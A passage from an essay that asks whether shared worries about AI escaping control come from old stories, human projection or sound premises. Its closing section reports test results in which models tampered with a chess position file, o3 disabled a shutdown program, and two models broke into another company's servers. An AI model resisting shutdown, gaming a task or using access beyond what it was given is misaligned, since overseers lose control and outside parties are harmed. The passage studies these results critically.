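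Evans and Maunder showed which lines people would draw and at what distance. This sets a demanding standard for explaining shared errors, because saying only that astronomers are suggestible would have explained any mistake. A good debunking explanation of the AI control concern should likewise predict the specific claims about machines that make up the concern, not only a general unease. The table applies this test to three candidate explanations.

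| Component claim | Old stories about creations | Reading human ambition into machines | Fear of servants' revolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines may surpass people | In part | No | No |
| Improvement may feed on itself | No | No | No |
| Machines may take control or displace people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A machine may carry out its instructions in unwanted ways | Yes | No | No |
| Switching it off may fail | Yes | Yes | In part |

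Among the possible shared sources of these claims, old stories account for the most. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the creature is stronger than its maker, who destroys its half-finished mate for fear that the pair would breed a race dangerous to mankind. Goethe's apprentice can't stop the broom he has enchanted, and splitting it with an axe leaves him with two. King Midas and the couple in "The Monkey's Paw" get exactly what they asked for and suffer for it. A reader of these stories could arrive at three of the claims, and part of a fourth, without knowing anything about computers.

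But the stories may have lasted because they describe a real problem. People have always had trouble telling others exactly what they want, for example when drafting contracts. If the tale of Midas survives because careless instructions often go wrong, its influence on warnings about AI doesn't fully discredit them, since part of its lesson is true. Wiener could use such tales to illustrate a problem he had also met in engineering.

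Fiction can also make people less worried about AI by making the danger harder to take seriously. In a 2024 survey of AI researchers, one respondent dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence by comparing it to HAL 9000 and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001* and *The Terminator*. Another complained that people treat AI as an evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Almost everyone has seen such films, so they explain why the idea is familiar better than they explain why some people believe it.

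The psychologist Steven Pinker blames a confusion between intelligence and motivation. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and pointed out that the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Because natural selection is a competition, human intelligence comes with a desire to dominate rivals and pile up resources. People have also used their intelligence to tame or exterminate other animals. According to Pinker, they then assume that a cleverer machine would treat them the same way.

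Pinker's account explains some warnings well, such as Vinge's comparison with rabbits, which draws on how one species treats another. It also predicts that people will expect a machine to fight for its survival, because they would fight for theirs. But it does not predict Wiener's warning, in which the machine has no ambition and does as its owner told it.

It also does not fit George Eliot's chapter, in which she deliberately removes human motives from the machines. In the machines' parliament that her narrator imagines, one member fires an electric current at another "entirely without animosity". The machines replace people because they do the work better and reproduce, and they have no consciousness, so they cannot want anything. Eliot may not have believed this, but she could evidently imagine people losing to machines without imagining that the machines hated them or wished to rule.

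Fear of revolt by servants has left clear traces in the language. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which manufactured workers rise up and kill their masters, and Čapek took it from a Czech word for forced labour. In Eliot's chapter, Trost calls machines "the slaves of our race". But Wiener feared a machine that obeys too literally, not one that rebels. Masters who feared a revolt also did not usually think that their servants were cleverer than they were, or would soon build cleverer ones.

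The fear should also have faded as servants became rare. Domestic service was one of the largest occupations in Victorian Britain but was a small one by the 1960s, while warnings about machines grew more common. This comparison is only rough, because many more people were thinking about machines by then and a story can persist after the conditions that produced it are gone. Still, a fear of servants seems unlikely to be the main reason that computer scientists who had never employed servants became worried in 2023.

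All three explanations predict that people will say machines may take control, so agreement on that claim is weak evidence, even though it is the most common of the five. None of the explanations predicts the claim that improvement will feed on itself. Agreement on that claim would be harder to explain away, but nearly everyone who made it after Good's better-known paper of 1965 could have got it from him. The argument from independence requires a claim that many people reached separately and that no common fear would have suggested. None of the five claims clearly meets both conditions.

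### The argument over Eliot's essay

In May 2025 David Gross posted Eliot's chapter on LessWrong under the title *AI Doomerism in 1879*, which started a long argument about what it meant for present-day warnings. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting (not the philosopher who wrote *Belief Dependence*), argued that worries already available in 1879 can't depend deeply on technical facts about deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. He suggested that they rest instead on the philosophical attitude that artificial life is bad or dangerous by default and biological life is good.

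Several people answered that he had confused having an idea with finding it probable. One wrote that it takes no great sophistication to suspect that something smarter than people might displace them, so anyone should consider the possibility. Evidence about actual machines then raises or lowers its probability, and this commenter thought it had made disaster somewhat less likely.

Barnett replied that he was talking only about people who think disaster is probable, and he gave an example. If someone could reach a 5% estimate of disaster by nineteenth-century reasoning alone, and the development of deep learning raised it to 95%, then deep learning would be the main source of that person's concern. Deep learning could not be the main source if the person's estimate had already been 95% before it was developed.

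In his example, the odds of disaster go from 1:19 to 19:1. To justify that change, the new evidence would have to be 361 times as probable if disaster is coming as if it is not. Someone who has moved that far should be able to point to something remarkable. Moving from 5% to 20% takes a ratio of less than 5, which a few surprising results could supply.

Another commenter split the estimate into two parts, the chance that highly capable machines will arrive soon and the chance of disaster if they do. New test scores can change the first part even if the second still rests on old reasoning. Suppose someone has always put the chance of disaster at 20% if such machines arrive within thirty years, and recent progress raises their estimate of the chance of arrival in that period from 10% to 80%. Their estimate of disaster by this route within thirty years rises from 2% to 16%, although they have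 learned nothing new about why the machines might be dangerous. Barnett objected that anyone who always expected such machines eventually shouldn't become more pessimistic just because time has passed. The objection is fair if the estimate covers all of the future, but not if it covers only the next thirty years.

One reply applied Barnett's argument to optimists. People in the nineteenth century could also have said that machines are only tools and that tools always serve their owners, but this does not show that a present-day optimist with technical reasons is secretly relying on that idea. Finding out why people believe something requires looking at the reasons they give and when they changed their minds.

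On that test, Barnett is right about some people and wrong about others. A commenter who disagreed with him accepted that Yudkowsky and others had formed their views ten or twenty years earlier and had not changed them much since, so deep learning can't have first convinced them. But Hinton had known the argument for years and changed his mind only after seeing how well neural networks learn. People who rely on the old reasoning alone share the same evidence, so a flaw in that reasoning would mislead all of them, however many there are.

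### Simple premises about goals and power

A more favourable explanation of why so many people have the same worry is that it follows from a few simple premises. People dominate other animals largely because they are more intelligent. Machines may become more intelligent than people. Almost any goal is easier for a machine to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve once somebody has switched it off. It is also difficult to give a machine exactly the intended goal. Anyone who accepts these premises will reach the same conclusion, that a very capable machine could be hard to control.

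If this explanation is correct, it is unsurprising that a novelist, a codebreaker and a physicist could all have had the same idea. The explanation doesn't discredit the idea, because people who reason from true premises will tend to be right. But repeated agreement would mainly show that the steps in the reasoning are easy, and would add little support for the premises, just as the agreement between Adams and Le Verrier added none for Bode's law.

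Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a general power that a machine can have in ever larger amounts. He describes it as a collection of devices for solving particular problems, each requiring its own knowledge. A machine would have to gather that knowledge by interacting with the world in real time, so faster thinking would not make it all-knowing. It would also need people to build its processors and give it control of equipment. Defenders of the premise can answer that a machine does not need to know everything to outdo its operators, and that people are already giving AI systems access to computers and money.

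Another of his reasons for doubt has not held up. In 2019 Pinker wrote that AI systems succeeded only on problems that required no stepwise or abstract reasoning. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI's agents found in 2026 required a great deal of both. His argument about the need to learn from the physical world is less affected, because mathematics can be done without physical interaction.

Pinker and his opponents most often argue about different things when they discuss the premise about power. He says that no law requires intelligent systems to become "ruthless megalomaniacs". Omohundro and Bostrom could agree, because their argument is that a machine would have reason to seek power as a means to its other goals. A machine whose only goal was to make paper clips would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could make no more paper clips once it was off. A better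 objection is that a real system may not pursue any goal that far. A program that answers a question and then stops has little use for more resources, and seizing them may be a slow and risky way to finish an ordinary job. The premise is most plausible for machines that work towards a distant goal with few limits on how they reach it.

Pinker also finds the paper-clip story self-refuting. It requires engineers who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. It also requires a machine that is clever enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand a request. He argues that understanding what a speaker means is part of intelligence. His own distinction between being smart and wanting something weakens this argument. A machine could understand what people meant and still lack any goal of doing it, as an employee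 may understand the boss's wishes and ignore them.

His point about testing is stronger. Deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their early twentieth-century peaks, because engineers and governments studied what went wrong and changed the designs. AI companies can do the same with faults that appear in small accidents. The method works less well for a fault that appears only once a machine is powerful enough to prevent anybody from fixing it. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether such faults exist.

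*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had recently written papers on AI. Respondents named the one thing that worried them most, without a list to choose from. Malicious use came first with about 11%, followed by misuse with 10% and misinformation with 9%. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. If the conclusion were so easy to reach, one might expect most AI researchers to worry about it.

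These figures don't show that 93% of researchers reject the premises, because a person can think that machines might escape control and still worry more about fraud, which is happening already. In Field's smaller survey, about half of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. The two results are compatible if many researchers accept the idea but consider the danger distant or manageable. O'Donovan and colleagues got answers from fewer than 8% of the people they contacted, and their survey ran in June and July 2024, before much of the recent progress. The survey still suggests that few experts put this worry first when nobody mentions it to them.

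### Testing the machines themselves

Since 2025 researchers have been able to test parts of the concern on AI systems that plan and act. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human player. The models could also run commands on the computer that hosted the game, and some sometimes tried to change the file that recorded the position to give themselves a winning one. This is a small example of a machine following its instructions in a way its makers did not want, although a critic could fairly reply that Palisade told the models to win and did not tell them to play by the rules.

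In another test that year, Palisade gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's model o3 often disabled the shutdown program and carried on with the problems. It occasionally did so even when told to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then examined the same test and found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions clearly stated that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems.

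Their result counts against the idea that o3 had a fixed drive to survive. It counts less against Wiener's warning that a machine may follow badly worded instructions to a result nobody wanted. Pinker could regard the episode as ordinary engineering, in which somebody tested a product, found a fault and corrected it. Each side can find some support in the experiment, depending on which component claim is in dispute.

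In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test. This incident is harder to attribute to the wording of the instructions. According to OpenAI, the models entered another company's servers to look for help with their assigned task. They could have done this without wanting power for its own sake, so the incident is closer to the argument about means than to the ambition that Pinker thinks people read into machines.

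Such results have their own common-source problem. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which includes *Frankenstein*, films about murderous computers and decades of argument about whether machines will resist being switched off. A model that disables a shutdown program may be imitating machines in stories. If so, its behaviour would be poor evidence for Bostrom's general claim that almost any goal leads to self-preservation. Resistance to its operators could still be dangerous, whatever the cause. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without the stories and warnings, then giving both the same test.

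There is also a selection effect. Researchers look for resistance to shutdown because people have warned about it for decades, and a test in which a model behaves oddly gets more attention than one in which nothing happens. To judge one alarming result, a reader needs to know how many situations the researchers tried and how often the model behaved normally.

But these problems are easier to deal with than the gaps in the historical record. A sceptic can rerun the shutdown test with different wording, as the researchers at Google DeepMind did, but nobody can ask Good whether he got the idea of self-improvement from Turing. The test's outcome does not depend on who first thought of the danger or whether that person had read *Erewhon*.

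The tests are still indirect. The astronomers in Berlin could point a telescope at Neptune, but researchers can't yet observe a machine that is better than people at everything, so they have to test weaker ones and judge how far the results will carry over. A model that doesn't resist shutdown today may lack the ability, and one that does resist may have a fault that its makers will fix long before it could do serious harm.
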